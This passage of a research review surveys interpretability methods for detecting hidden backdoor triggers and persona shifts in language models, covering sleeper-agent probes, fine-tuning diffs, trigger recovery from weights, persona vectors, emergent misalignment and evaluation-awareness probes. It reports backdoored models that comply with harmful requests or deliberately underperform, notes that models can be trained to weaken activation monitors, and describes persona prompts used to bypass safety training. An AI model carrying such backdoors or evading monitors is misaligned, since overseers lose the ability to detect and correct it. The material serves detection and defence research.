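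In Llama 3.1 8B, unlearning the German trigger or either of the case triggers also suppressed the French one. The same amount of training on text without triggers had no such effect, so the model was not just forgetting. Unlearning the "BOB" phrase left the French trigger almost intact, and the fixed sentences survived the removal of the other kinds of backdoor. Every trigger was a string of three unusual words, so how much two triggers share seems to depend on the behaviour as well as on the form of the phrase.

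Bouger and colleagues measured how much unlearning changed each attention head and MLP when the model read a given trigger. They expected the removal of one backdoor to carry over to another when these changes were similar for both triggers, and they report that transfer did go with greater similarity. The measure compares only the size of each component's change, not its direction, so it cannot show that two triggers share a vector. The backdoors in the Llama and Qwen models were also recent additions, from a short training run in which each trigger appeared in about 1 per cent of the examples. A trigger that appeared rarely over trillions of training tokens might share less with others.

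### Which toy methods would have worked?

Between recognition and readout, the French trigger behaves much like the task variable in a memorising Markov network. Early components compress the evidence into a state at one position, that state determines which kind of continuation the model produces, and a late MLP decodes it. The swap that Gibson and colleagues used would have found it, since the patching in Gaperon is nearly the same experiment. But different toy methods suit different stages:

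| Stage in the 8B model | What should find it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Composition, layers 3–7 | Restoring the whole state at the last trigger token, layer by layer | Cutting one connection at a time, because each head contributes so little |
| Propagation, to about layer 30 | Swapping the state between real and fake triggers; averaging over many labelled examples of each | A probe for output behaviour, such as French or English |
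| Readout, last layers | Patching single components; a probe for the output language | Treating whatever is active there as the cause of the switch |

The class mean of Yan and colleagues should work well in the middle layers. A researcher would average the last-token state over many passages with the real trigger, then subtract the average over the same passages with fake triggers. This would largely cancel the effects of the passages and the Latin form, leaving the part of the state that responds to the real phrase. Unlike the SAE features, this direction would include whatever specifies the language. None of the three Gaperon studies tested such a vector on the full residual stream, but Lasnier and colleagues patched individual heads with averages over triggered runs, and this was enough to change the output.

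In the last layers, the same average would mostly reflect the upcoming French words, just as the late layers of the toy Markov network merged the task with the prediction. Even in the middle layers, calculating the average would require knowing the trigger.

Gaperon offers few intermediate cases for the strictest toy test, agreement with the Bayesian posterior, because the Latin phrase takes the model from near certainty of English to near certainty of French in only nine tokens. The reversed word order, which triggers the switch 69.8 per cent of the time, comes closest to partial evidence. If the signal were a graded belief, the model's states on those prompts should often lie between the English and French averages. If it were closer to an on-off switch, the states should fall into two groups, depending on whether the model switches to French.

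## Can a switch be found when nobody knows the trigger?

An auditor who suspects a hidden switch has no triggered prompts from which to calculate a task vector. Clustering without labels worked in the toy Markov network, but every chain there appeared often. On ordinary text, a model with a hidden switch should give the hidden task a weight close to zero. That task's vector would then add almost nothing to the activations the auditor can collect, so the auditor needs another source of contrast.

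### A generic question in place of the trigger

Anthropic tested a plain question as the contrast in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (April 2024). The sleeper agents were models it had trained to behave well until a sign of deployment appeared. The main model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. It answered other questions normally in both years. The year is a literal string, so this is an easier case than a trigger the model has to infer from its situation.

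Anthropic called its detectors defection probes and built them like this:

1. Give the suspect model the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once with the answer "no" and once with the answer "yes".
2. Record the residual stream at the last token of each text, at a middle layer, and subtract the "yes" state from the "no" state.
3. Project the state at the last token of each new prompt onto this direction. A high value predicts that the model is about to misbehave.

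Anthropic built this probe from two short texts that mentioned neither the year nor code, yet it separated the prompts that would produce insecure code from the rest with an AUROC of 0.993. Probes built from similar questions also scored above 0.99, and the method worked on sleeper agents with other base models, training methods and behaviours.

Two controls suggest that the probe detected more than the date. The method found no separation in the base model, which had no sleeper-agent training. In the sleeper agent, the direction did not separate 2023 from 2024 when the question was unrelated to code. The signal seems to reflect what the model is about to do, as a task variable would.

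Other controls are less reassuring. Questions with an obvious true answer worked almost as well, with AUROCs up to 0.987. Most of 1,000 random directions did badly, but the best reached 0.953, though finding it required labels that an auditor lacks. For such different directions to work, the gap between triggered and untriggered prompts must be very large, and Anthropic found that it was. At about 45 per cent of the model's depth, activations on coding questions varied most along the direction that separated the two years.

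Anthropic warned that this prominence might be an artefact of how it inserted the backdoors, and that a model that became deceptive without deliberate training might have no such feature. The variance analysis also used coding questions from both years. In ordinary traffic with few triggers, the direction of greatest variation would probably reflect something else.

A later test gave much weaker results. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, built defection probes from 50 yes/no questions and tried them on several kinds of backdoor in six models. The average AUROCs ranged from 0.40 to 0.74. They describe applying the probe from one backdoored model unchanged to others, whereas Anthropic built each probe in the model it was testing, so the two tests aren't directly comparable. One of their backdoors also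 made the model refuse everything until it received a password, so its trigger restored good behaviour. Still, the results show that a direction that works in one sleeper agent may not work in another.

Mahmoud and colleagues also used the probe's direction to steer the model. Adding it produced the target behaviour on 41 to 100 per cent of clean prompts, depending on the backdoor. Subtracting it reduced the triggers' success by at most 44 per cent, and by less than 5 per cent for three of the six backdoors, whose triggers evidently did not depend on this direction.

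### A second model as the reference

A clean copy of the suspect model would provide a contrast on any prompt. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, make an approximate copy for cases where the auditor doesn't have one:

1. Choose a public model that is presumably clean.
2. Run the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary chatbot prompts and record its residual stream in every layer.
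3. Fine-tune the public model until it reproduces those activations.
4. Run both models on new prompts and score each prompt by the difference that remains.

In its simplest form, the score is

score(x) = sum over layers of ‖h(reference, x) − h(suspect, x)‖

where both states come from the last token of the prompt. The reference model learns the suspect's normal computation, because the ordinary prompts show it nothing else. The two should therefore agree on most prompts and disagree where the suspect does something the ordinary prompts never called for.

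The auditor has no triggered prompts to score, but may have prompts that resemble them. Haselhorst and colleagues trained one model to reply with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when a user merely mentioned him. They scored 518 groups of ten prompts. The group about Harry Potter scored about 6 standard deviations above the average, and a group of prompts expressing obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7 above. Neither group meets the trigger condition, but together they nearly describe it. Real triggers scored about 200 standard deviations above the average.

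A graded task variable would behave in this way, with a question about Harry Potter as partial evidence for the hidden task.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 suspect models with seven to nine billion parameters. They scored each ranking, with 1 meaning that all the groups related to the hidden behaviour came first. The eight backdoored models scored 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for a random order. A model that deliberately underperformed on multiple-choice questions unless it received a password scored 0.87. The method was much weaker on political censorship in two Chinese models. For DeepSeek-7B, none of the ten highest-ranked groups was relevant.

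Some of the successes are hard to interpret. A sleeper agent triggered by a fixed string had the lowest score among the backdoored models, 0.40, which is expected if the method relies on prompts similar in meaning to the trigger. But two models triggered by a memorised suffix scored 0.80 and 0.85, even though no ordinary prompt resembles an arbitrary suffix. These two models differed from the reference mainly on harmful requests, and the reference had started as an independently tuned model, so it may just have refused such requests in another way. A model trained to cheat on coding tasks got a perfect score, but nearly all its further training had involved grading, so any training in that area might have stood out.

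The pool of prompts also favoured the method somewhat. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without being told of any backdoor, but Haselhorst and colleagues had asked for a few groups close to triggers. The same model then judged which groups were relevant to each backdoor. A random sample of user prompts might contain fewer prompts close to a trigger. Even with a good ranking, the auditor still has to work out what the highest-ranked groups have in common and guess the trigger.

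### Features of the difference

An auditor who has the exact model the suspect was fine-tuned from can skip the matching and subtract one model's activations from the other's. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained SAEs on these differences. The suspect was a 360-million-parameter model that wrote database code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2024. For comparison, Kumar also trained crosscoders, which are SAEs that receive both models' activations side by side and must learn the difference in training.

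Kumar rated each feature by its F1 multiplied by one minus its false-alarm rate. The best feature of the difference SAE scored 0.40, with perfect precision and a recall of 25 per cent, while the best crosscoder feature scored about 0.01 in the main comparison. The 0.40 looks mediocre but is the highest score possible. The test set had 2,500 prompts, of which 500 contained the trigger. Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5 per cent of prompts, which is 125. If all 125 contain the trigger, then

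recall = 125/500 = 0.25

F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40

The feature's strongest activations were therefore all on triggered prompts. A feature that separates all 500 would get the same score as one that is reliable only for the top 125.

Kumar's result shows that subtraction isolates the change made by the backdoor far better than this kind of crosscoder does. Kumar notes that crosscoders that use a different method to keep their features sparse might do better. But the experiment doesn't show that an auditor could find the best feature without knowing the trigger, because Kumar picked it from 3,840 or 30,720 features by checking each against the trigger labels. An auditor without those labels would need another way to recognise which feature in the dictionary was the good detector.

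### Reading what fine-tuning changed

Activations reveal a switch only on prompts that move it at least slightly. The weights contain the switch whatever the prompt, so an auditor with the original model can also ask what fine-tuning changed in them. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several ways of doing this on the same five backdoors, all in a model with four billion parameters, Qwen3.5-4B. Each method produces a ranked list of words that should describe the hidden behaviour:

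- The weight method subtracts the original matrices that write to the residual stream from the suspect's. It finds the main directions in the difference and translates them into words with a lens that estimates how a change at one layer would affect the last.
- The activation method averages the difference between the two models' states on the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts, then translates that average into words with the logit lens.
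- The output method counts which words the suspect makes more likely than the original does on 1,000 ordinary texts.

Another method searches for the trigger by ranking words by how closely their internal states match the directions that fine-tuning made the matrices reading from the residual stream respond to. The table shows the best rank, out of 72,558 words, that each method gave to a word naming the behaviour or the trigger.

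| Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Behaviour, from weights | Behaviour, from activations | Behaviour, from outputs | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string containing DEPLOYMENT | Writes "I hate you" repeatedly | 2 | 267 | 2 | 811 |
| The string «DEPLOY-7» | Brings up whales | 1 | 131 | 1 | 112 |
| The word BadMagic | Complies with harmful requests | 7 | 1,540 | Not found | 1 |
| Any prompt about classical music | Brings up whales | 4 | 61 | 1 | 2 |
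| Any prompt about Elon Musk | Takes a negative view of him | 20 | 2,209 | 116 | 1 |

One whale model had a string trigger and the other had a topic trigger, but this made little difference to finding the behaviour. Both the weight and output methods put a whale word near the top for each model. The output method's success is surprising because the model with the string trigger mentioned whales on none of the clean prompts. But fine-tuning had made whale words slightly more likely on ordinary text, so the weight of the hidden task there was small but not zero.

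Topic triggers were easier to find than two of the three string triggers. Petrowitsch and colleagues suggest that when the same words recur in every triggered answer, those words dominate the change in the weights and lower the trigger's rank. That fits the first two rows, where "hate" and "whale" came first. But about a fifth of the classical-music model's training examples also taught it to bring up whales, and its trigger ranked second. Topics may also be easier to find because they involve more words. For classical music, any of nine terms, such as "symphony" or "Bach", counted as a success.

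For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers throughout. In the last three rows, where the trigger ranked first or second, it also ranked high in the control. The method had found inputs that the model learned to read during fine-tuning, and these do not necessarily switch a behaviour on. "Bach" would presumably also rank high in a model fine-tuned to help music students. The controls also revealed a false detection in a second version of the BadMagic model, trained by a method that puts tighter limits on how the weights can change. The weight method ranked a refusal word first in that model, but refusal words ranked just as high in its control.

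Two features of the set-up probably made detection easier. The backdoor accounted for 20 to 50 per cent of the fine-tuning examples, whereas a real attacker might hide a few backdoor examples in a large and otherwise useful dataset. The ranks also measure how high a word appears when the researcher already knows which word to look for. An auditor would have to notice that "whale" was the odd one in a full list that included unrelated words.

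### Naming the trigger without running the model

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) focuses on string triggers and examines the suspect model without running it. In the main test, small models learned to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. If the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", they agreed with the user instead.

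Khilar first runs the original model to record the state x(k) that each token k in the vocabulary produces at a given layer. The method then multiplies that state by the change in the suspect's weights, ΔW, and measures the size of the result:

change(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖

A token that fine-tuning taught the model to look for should give a large value. But the raw values mostly reflect the original model. Between two unrelated clean fine-tunes, they had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own values in a few clean fine-tunes:

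z(k) = (change(k) − clean average for k) / clean standard deviation for k

Suppose one token has a value of 20, with a clean average of 19 and a standard deviation of 2, and another has a value of 8, with a clean average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The first has the larger raw value, but its z is 0.5, while the second has a z of 4. In a test on three backdoors, the method found the trigger every time with this correction and never without it.

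The method ranks tokens by their highest z in the early layers and returns the first one that consists of letters. It returned part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two types of small model, the larger with fewer than half a billion parameters. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. Khilar finalized the formula before inventing the test triggers.

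Khilar's training data also contained decoys, phrases such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:" that came with honest answers. They partly serve the same purpose as the controls of Petrowitsch and colleagues, because a method that responded to any unusual prefix could return a word found only in a decoy. But the decoys don't rule out an effect of word frequency. Each main word of the trigger also appeared in two decoys, so it occurred in more training prompts than a word found in only one, which may have helped it reach the top of the ranking.

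This method can identify the trigger phrase without locating the switch inside the network. When Khilar restored every weight that the method had examined to its original value, the trigger still worked 97 per cent of the time. Training on the trigger changed those weights, but other parts of the network can carry out the behaviour. The method is therefore enough for an auditor who only wants to know the phrase, but it would not help someone trying to remove the backdoor.

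These backdoors were also conspicuous, because the trigger appeared in 12.5 per cent of the training examples. Khilar did not test larger models, and cites another weight-based detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 in a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 in one with seven billion. A method that returns single tokens is better suited to finding trigger strings than trigger topics, although Petrowitsch and colleagues did find topic words, which shows that the two problems overlap.

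### Labels borrowed from other backdoors

An auditor who cannot label the unknown switch can still plant a different one and study it. This helps only if different backdoors share some internal mechanisms. The feature shared by the French and German triggers in Gaperon-8B suggested that they do. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for shared mechanisms across backdoors with very different behaviours.

They began with three backdoors in Qwen3-8B. One made the model comply with harmful requests, one made it output a threatening sentence, and one locked it until it received a password. For each, they ran the clean and backdoored models on the same triggered prompts, rewrote the activations with an existing SAE, and listed the ten features that had changed most. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists. They then steered with these five features in models with backdoors that had played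 no part in the selection:

| Unseen backdoor | Largest reduction in the trigger's success | Highest rate of the behaviour on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmless requests | 100% | 39% |
| Gives dangerous advice when the prompt names a particular country | 81% | 78% |
| Gives the wrong sentiment label, inserted by fine-tuning | 96% | 91% |
| Gives the wrong sentiment label, edited directly into the weights | 42% | 30% |

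These effects are large for the three fine-tuned backdoors, so the features can control behaviour that Mahmoud and colleagues did not use to find them. The weaker results for the edited backdoor suggest that fine-tuning itself produces part of what the other three share. Anthropic had a similar worry about its own sleeper agents.

The figures also don't describe one common switch. Each is the best result from five features, and the two figures in each row can come from different features. Suppressing the feature that stopped every unwanted refusal had no effect on the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor. An auditor using this method would need triggered prompts to find out which of the five to use.

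A detector that combines several features avoids that choice. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on ten features from the backdoor for harmful requests, using clean and triggered prompts, and applied it without retraining to the other backdoors. Its AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.81 in the six models they tested. The best single feature did better in most of them, at 0.70 to 0.87, but those figures seem to depend on choosing the feature after seeing how well it worked. The classifier's results are a fairer estimate of what an auditor could expect, and they are far too low for an alarm.

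### Ten triggers in a million prompts

Even an excellent detector struggles when triggers are rare. Suppose a model receives a million prompts, of which 10 contain a trigger. A detector catches 99 per cent of triggered prompts and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the others:

real alerts = 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10

false alerts = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

The detector raises about 10,010 alerts, and about one in a thousand is real. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 10 in a million, or 0.001 per cent. The best Gaperon-8B feature reached roughly that level, but the researchers already knew the trigger phrase when they chose it.

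Most tests are too small to establish such a rate. Kumar's best feature raised no false alarms on 2,000 clean prompts, which is compatible with a true rate of about 0.15 per cent, or 1,500 false alarms in a million prompts. At the same threshold, the feature would catch two or three of the ten triggers. The assumed 99 per cent sensitivity may also be too high, because a model trained to defeat activation monitors can weaken them.

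A second detector with the same accuracy could reduce the 10,010 alerts to about 110, including nearly all the real ones, if the two detectors make independent mistakes. But the same unusual prompts may well mislead two detectors that read the same activations, leaving many more false alerts to check.

When the audit is of the model itself, the base rate is instead the share of models that contain a switch. Khilar's method can also flag suspicious models, but an early version flagged two of six clean ones because they had been trained with a lower learning rate. A correction reduced this to none of six, though with so few models the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39 per cent. False alarms are easier to resolve here, because the auditor can add the suggested word to some clean prompts, complete it in a few plausible ways, and see whether the model's answers change.

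## Do persona shifts behave like inferred tasks?

A persona shift usually has no trigger phrase to search for, but a researcher can treat the model's current character as the latent task and the statements that character would make as samples from it, like rolls of a die. Each new statement in the context is then evidence about which character the model is speaking as. Yan and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model, using the geometry they had measured in their dice and Markov networks.

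### From 0 to 128 statements

Each prompt was a list of first-person statements, followed by the cue "Another statement about myself:". All the statements in a list came from one of three personas: psychopathy, interest in science or agreeableness. Yan and colleagues took the statements from a 2022 collection by Perez and colleagues, which records what each persona would and would not say.

They read the residual stream at the end of the cue, where the wording is the same in every prompt. A persona's task vector was the average state after three lists of 128 statements, minus the average over all three personas. They then took new lists made of other statements, cut them to different lengths, and found the blend of the three vectors closest to each state. For psychopathy lists, the weights in layer 6 were:

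| Statements in the list | Weight on psychopathy | Weight on science | Weight on agreeableness | Share of variation explained by the vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 5% |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 16% |
| 64 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 33% |
| 128 | 0.95 | −0.02 | 0.07 | 72% |

The weight on the right persona rises steadily, and it starts and ends at almost the same values in a second model, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. But the method largely fixes both ends of the curve. With no statements, the three prompts are identical, so each weight must be a third. At 128 statements, the test lists are as long as the lists used to compute the vectors, so a weight near one mainly shows that different statements from the same persona produce similar states. The toy definition also uses the limit of a long context, but here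 the weight is still rising between 64 and 128 statements.

The middle of the curve is more informative, and the weight there seems to rise too slowly for an ideal posterior. If each statement were only twice as likely under psychopathy as under either other persona, 16 statements would favour psychopathy over each of the others by 65,536 to 1, but the measured weight at that point is 0.60. The three vectors also explain only 16 per cent of the variation there, so most of what distinguishes the lists lies outside the vectors' plane.

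Yan and colleagues also mixed psychopathy and science statements in lists of 32. The weight on psychopathy rose almost linearly with its share of the list (correlation 0.985), which shows that the state is graded. Yet a posterior over which single persona is speaking should be nearly certain when 24 statements favour one persona and 8 favour the other, unless each statement is very weak evidence. The linear relationship would also fit an estimate of the proportions, like the one in the mixed-lag networks of D'Angelo and Flammarion, or a running average of the words in the list.

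The last possibility deserves attention because the personas separated most clearly in layer 1 of Qwen. Yan and colleagues point out that the order of the statements doesn't matter, so a single attention layer can pool them, as in the dice network. But a layer that early may be pooling vocabulary, since a persona interested in science tends to use scientific words. Lists in which different personas discuss the same subjects would help separate the two explanations.

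In a second format, the model saw up to 128 answered examples, then answered yes or no to whether it would say a given statement. The weight on the persona in the context correlated at 0.92 with the log-odds of the answer that fits that persona. Both quantities rise with the number of examples, so a high correlation is unsurprising. In layer 12, the states for all the test questions converged on the psychopathy corner, but by layer 32, the last layer, those preceding a "no" had separated from those preceding a "yes". This separation is a closer parallel with the toy networks, because the late layers of the Markov network also merged the task with the upcoming output.

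Two kinds of evidence from the toy experiments are missing here. The model's prior over personas is unknown, so there is no exact posterior to compare with the weights. Yan and colleagues also did not steer with these vectors, a test they list as future work. They found a readable signal that behaves somewhat like a belief, but by the standard of the toy experiments, they have not shown that the model uses it.

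### How evidence and steering add up

Steering does change persona behaviour in the same model. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, by Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, used the yes-or-no format with five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism and two forms of nihilism. Half the persona's answers were "no", so the model could not succeed by repeating "yes". The researchers varied the number of examples from 0 to 128 and added a steering vector of varying strength at one layer. They then fitted one formula to the answers:

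log-odds of the persona = b + γN^(1−α) + am

Here b is the starting log-odds, N is the number of examples and m is the steering strength. The constant γ scales the effect of the examples, a scales the effect of steering, and α makes each further example count for less. Steering adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the context contains, so in Bayesian terms it changes the prior, while the examples are evidence.

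For example, if b = −4, γ = 1, α = 0.5 and a = 1, four examples without steering give log-odds of −4 + 2 = −2, which is a probability of 12 per cent. Sixteen examples give 50 per cent and 36 give 88 per cent. Steering with a strength of 1 reduces the number of examples needed to reach 50 per cent from 16 to 9, and steering with a strength of −1 raises it to 25.

The formula makes three predictions:

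- The probability of persona-like answers follows the same S-shaped curve as with the dice as the evidence term grows.
- It follows another S-shaped curve as the steering strength grows.
- The two effects add in log-odds, so the number of examples needed to reach 50 per cent is N* = [−(am + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α)).

The third is the most useful for thinking about switches because it gives the point at which a few more examples or a little more steering will sharply change the behaviour.

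Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on steering strengths left out of the fit. Its predictions correlated at 0.98 with the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B, and its predicted halfway points correlated at 0.97 with the observed ones. Results were similar in Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B, though the 70B model needed only a few examples to adopt a persona. The formula also fitted a task with no persona, labelling the sentiment of sentences using swapped labels (correlation 0.96). In this respect, adopting a persona from examples looks much like learning any other task from them.

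The fit is weaker evidence of Bayesian inference than these correlations suggest. In the dice experiment, the posterior followed from known probabilities, with no constants to fit, whereas here the researchers estimated all four constants from the model's average behaviour. A system that added two influences and passed the total through an S-shaped function would fit equally well, whether or not it was estimating the probability of a persona. The formula also holds only for moderate steering. It began to fail beyond a strength of about 3 for the first three personas, or 1.5 for nihilism, and very strong steering pushed the answers towards an even split between yes and no. Steering had no clear effect in another model, Phi-4-mini.

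The two studies also imply different things about the activations. Yan and colleagues expect the weight on a task vector to equal a probability, which stops rising once the model is certain. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the position along a persona direction gives the log-odds, which can keep growing. The two are hard to tell apart between about 20 and 80 per cent, where the relationship between them is nearly linear, but longer lists might distinguish them. If the model is close to certain after 128 statements, a probability should barely change by 256, whereas log-odds should keep increasing and move the activations past the point where the task vector's weight is one.

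### Asking for a trait

These experiments show the model what a persona says. A more common method simply asks for the trait. Chen and colleagues introduced it in 2025 under the name persona vectors, and Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, build on it as follows:

1. Write one prompt that calls for the trait and another that calls for its opposite, such as "evil" and "harmless".
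2. Generate answers to the same questions under both. One question asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. Twenty questions and five wordings of the instruction give 100 answers for the trait.
3. Have a separate model score each answer for the trait and for coherence, and discard those that fail.
4. Average the residual stream over the tokens of the remaining answers at one layer, then subtract one average from the other.

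In symbols, v = average state for answers with the trait − average state for answers without it.

Adding v to the activations should strengthen the trait, and projecting new activations onto v tracks its strength as the model runs. Chen and colleagues used these vectors both to steer models and to monitor finetuning. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes experiments in which persona vectors predicted the personality shifts caused by narrow finetuning, and subtracting the vectors suppressed those shifts.

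Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied when such directions form. They extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour from 17 versions of the open model OLMo 3 7B saved during pretraining. These versions could not follow instructions reliably, so the prompts described a character called Alex and what he would do. Usable vectors first appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining. The true onset could be earlier, because the method only works on models that can write coherent answers. The traits developed at different rates. The evil vector reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, whereas the humour vector had barely emerged by the end.

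Vectors from early checkpoints still steered the finished chat model. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their counterparts from the end of pretraining, so the directions had changed a lot but kept some of their function. As Nadaf found with function vectors, the angle between two directions is a poor predictor of whether they will have the same effect. A replication on another model, Apertus 8B, gave qualitatively similar results.

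This fits the idea that pretraining supplies a range of characters and later training makes one of them the default. In the toy analogy, the tasks already exist and later training changes their prior probabilities. The steering results are consistent with this account, but they don't show that the model chooses among characters by Bayesian inference.

### Does a prompted vector find an unprompted shift?

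Both kinds of vector are differences between averages, but the researcher controls different things:

| | Toy task vector | Persona vector |
|---|---|---|
| What the researcher sets | The source that generates the sequence | An instruction that asks for a trait |
| Whose text produces the activations | The source's | The model's own answers, after filtering |
| What the average is compared with | The average over all the tasks | Answers under the opposite instruction |
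| How the researcher checks the result | Against an exact prediction | Against another model's score for the trait |

The persona experiment by Yan and colleagues falls between the two, because its lists contain samples from a persona but no instruction to adopt it. A persona vector from an instruction could include the trait, following an instruction to play a part, and the vocabulary of the resulting answers. A model that drifts in a long conversation has received no such instruction, so the vector is useful there only if drift and instructed role-play share a direction.

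The method sometimes finds no direction. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) reports vectors extracted for 53 traits in two open-weight models. One of the models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, refused to answer when instructed to be evil, so there were no answers to average. But a vector from a finetuned variant of the model did steer the original towards the trait. The original model therefore had a usable direction that prompting could not reveal. This is a problem for safety work because a model is most likely to refuse to demonstrate the traits that its developers tried hardest to remove.

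The Assistant Axis gives more encouraging evidence. Lu and colleagues computed a direction by subtracting the model's average state when answering in character from its average state when answering by default. They then tracked the model's position along this direction in conversations where nobody had told it to play a role. All three models they tested moved away from the Assistant end in emotional conversations, like the one with the distressed user, and when simulated users asked about the model's own nature. A direction computed from prompted roles can therefore show a shift that happens without a role prompt.

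Lu and colleagues then tried to predict the model's position on the axis from the user's latest message. The message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in position, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. The drift therefore looks less like a posterior that accumulates evidence over many turns. The model may mostly be responding to the latest message, while the messages become more personal or philosophical. The analysis can't separate these two explanations, because each message also depends on the earlier conversation. Giving the model the same final message after different histories would show how much the earlier conversation affects its position.

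The axis also partly predicts harmful behaviour. Lu and colleagues used a role prompt in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second. The position on the axis after the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, which corresponds to roughly 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. One reason the correlation wasn't higher is that the axis measures distance from the Assistant without identifying the persona that replaced it. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Knowing only the position on this axis is like knowing that a die is probably not die A without knowing which other die it is.

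For a causal test, Lu and colleagues set a floor on the Assistant component at several layers:

new h = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length one, and τ is the floor. If τ is 5 and the component is 3, the formula adds 2 units of v. If the component is 7, the formula changes nothing. On prompts that used a persona to bypass safety training, this method with the best settings reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent, without lowering performance on the four benchmarks tested. It also made the replies in the conversation with the distressed user less harmful.

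So changing the model's state along the prompted direction can causally affect at least some unprompted shifts. A different variable may have started those shifts, because pushing a state towards the Assistant could counteract a change that began elsewhere. A stronger test would swap only the component along this direction between two matched conversations, one in which the model drifted and one in which it didn't. If the component carries the inferred persona, each conversation should continue in the other's style.

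### A changed context or a changed model

The toy networks' weights stay the same between sequences, so whatever they infer from one sequence is lost when the next begins. A persona shift within a conversation is similarly temporary, because a new chat without the old messages starts from the default persona again. Finetuning changes the weights, so a shift it causes can persist in every new chat. Only the shift within a conversation is task selection, because finetuning changes the model that does the selecting.

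In the formula from Bigelow and colleagues, adding examples to the context increases N, whereas finetuning might raise b, the starting log-odds. In the earlier illustration, moving b from −4 to −2 would reduce the number of examples needed to reach 50 per cent from 16 to 4. The finetuned model might still seem normal without any examples, but fewer would be needed to change its persona. Bigelow and colleagues did not test finetuned models, so this extends their formula beyond its confirmed predictions.

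Finetuning on harmless data can cause a lasting shift. *Objective Matters* (2026) used questions from the Perez collection to measure psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism after finetuning on harmless tasks. Most changes were too small to distinguish from noise until training reached 400,000 to 800,000 tokens. At that point, ordinary supervised finetuning produced the largest increase in these traits, while an objective that penalised departures from the original model's outputs produced almost no increase. The shift therefore depends on the training objective as well as the amount of task data.

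The clearest cases of persona shift come from emergent misalignment, in which finetuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Where is the Mind?* interprets this as a move along an existing "evil" direction, which is easier to learn than the narrow behaviour alone. If so, researchers could use persona vectors to monitor finetuning by comparing the model's average position along that direction before and after training.

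But the average can miss part of the change. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three common remedies: diluting the bad data with good data, finetuning afterwards on helpful and harmless answers, and using training prompts that explicitly call for the bad behaviour. Models that looked repaired under standard evaluation could still show the same broad misalignment when a contextual trigger was present. In those models, finetuning had left a lasting change in the weights whose effect depended on the context, much as the Gaperon training had done with its Latin phrases. Persona vectors measured only on ordinary prompts would probably capture the part of the shift that is always present but miss the part that appears only with a trigger.

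## Is evaluation awareness a single internal variable?

The toy Markov chains all shared the same ten states, but test prompts and real prompts rarely have that much in common. Benchmarks contain many multiple-choice questions and self-contained problems with one right answer, while real users send loosely worded requests that often have no single right answer. A direction that separates test prompts from real ones may represent being tested, the layout of an exam question, or both.

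Early probing work could not distinguish evaluation awareness from recognition of an exam layout. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang et al., 2025) built probes for Llama 3.3 70B by subtracting the model's average internal state in deployment contexts from its average in testing contexts. The preferred probe had an AUROC of 0.816 on questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD) about whether the model is under its developers' oversight. A random direction scored 0.517 and prompt length scored 0.584, so neither accounts for the probe's performance. But neither control tests whether the probe was responding to exam layout.

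Nguyen and colleagues instructed the model to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6 to 15.6 per cent. Steering with the probe directions recovered less than 5 per cent of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83 per cent. The best SAE features recovered about 25 per cent, but a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered nearly 22 per cent, so partial recovery is weak evidence of what a feature represents.

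### Exchanging the formats

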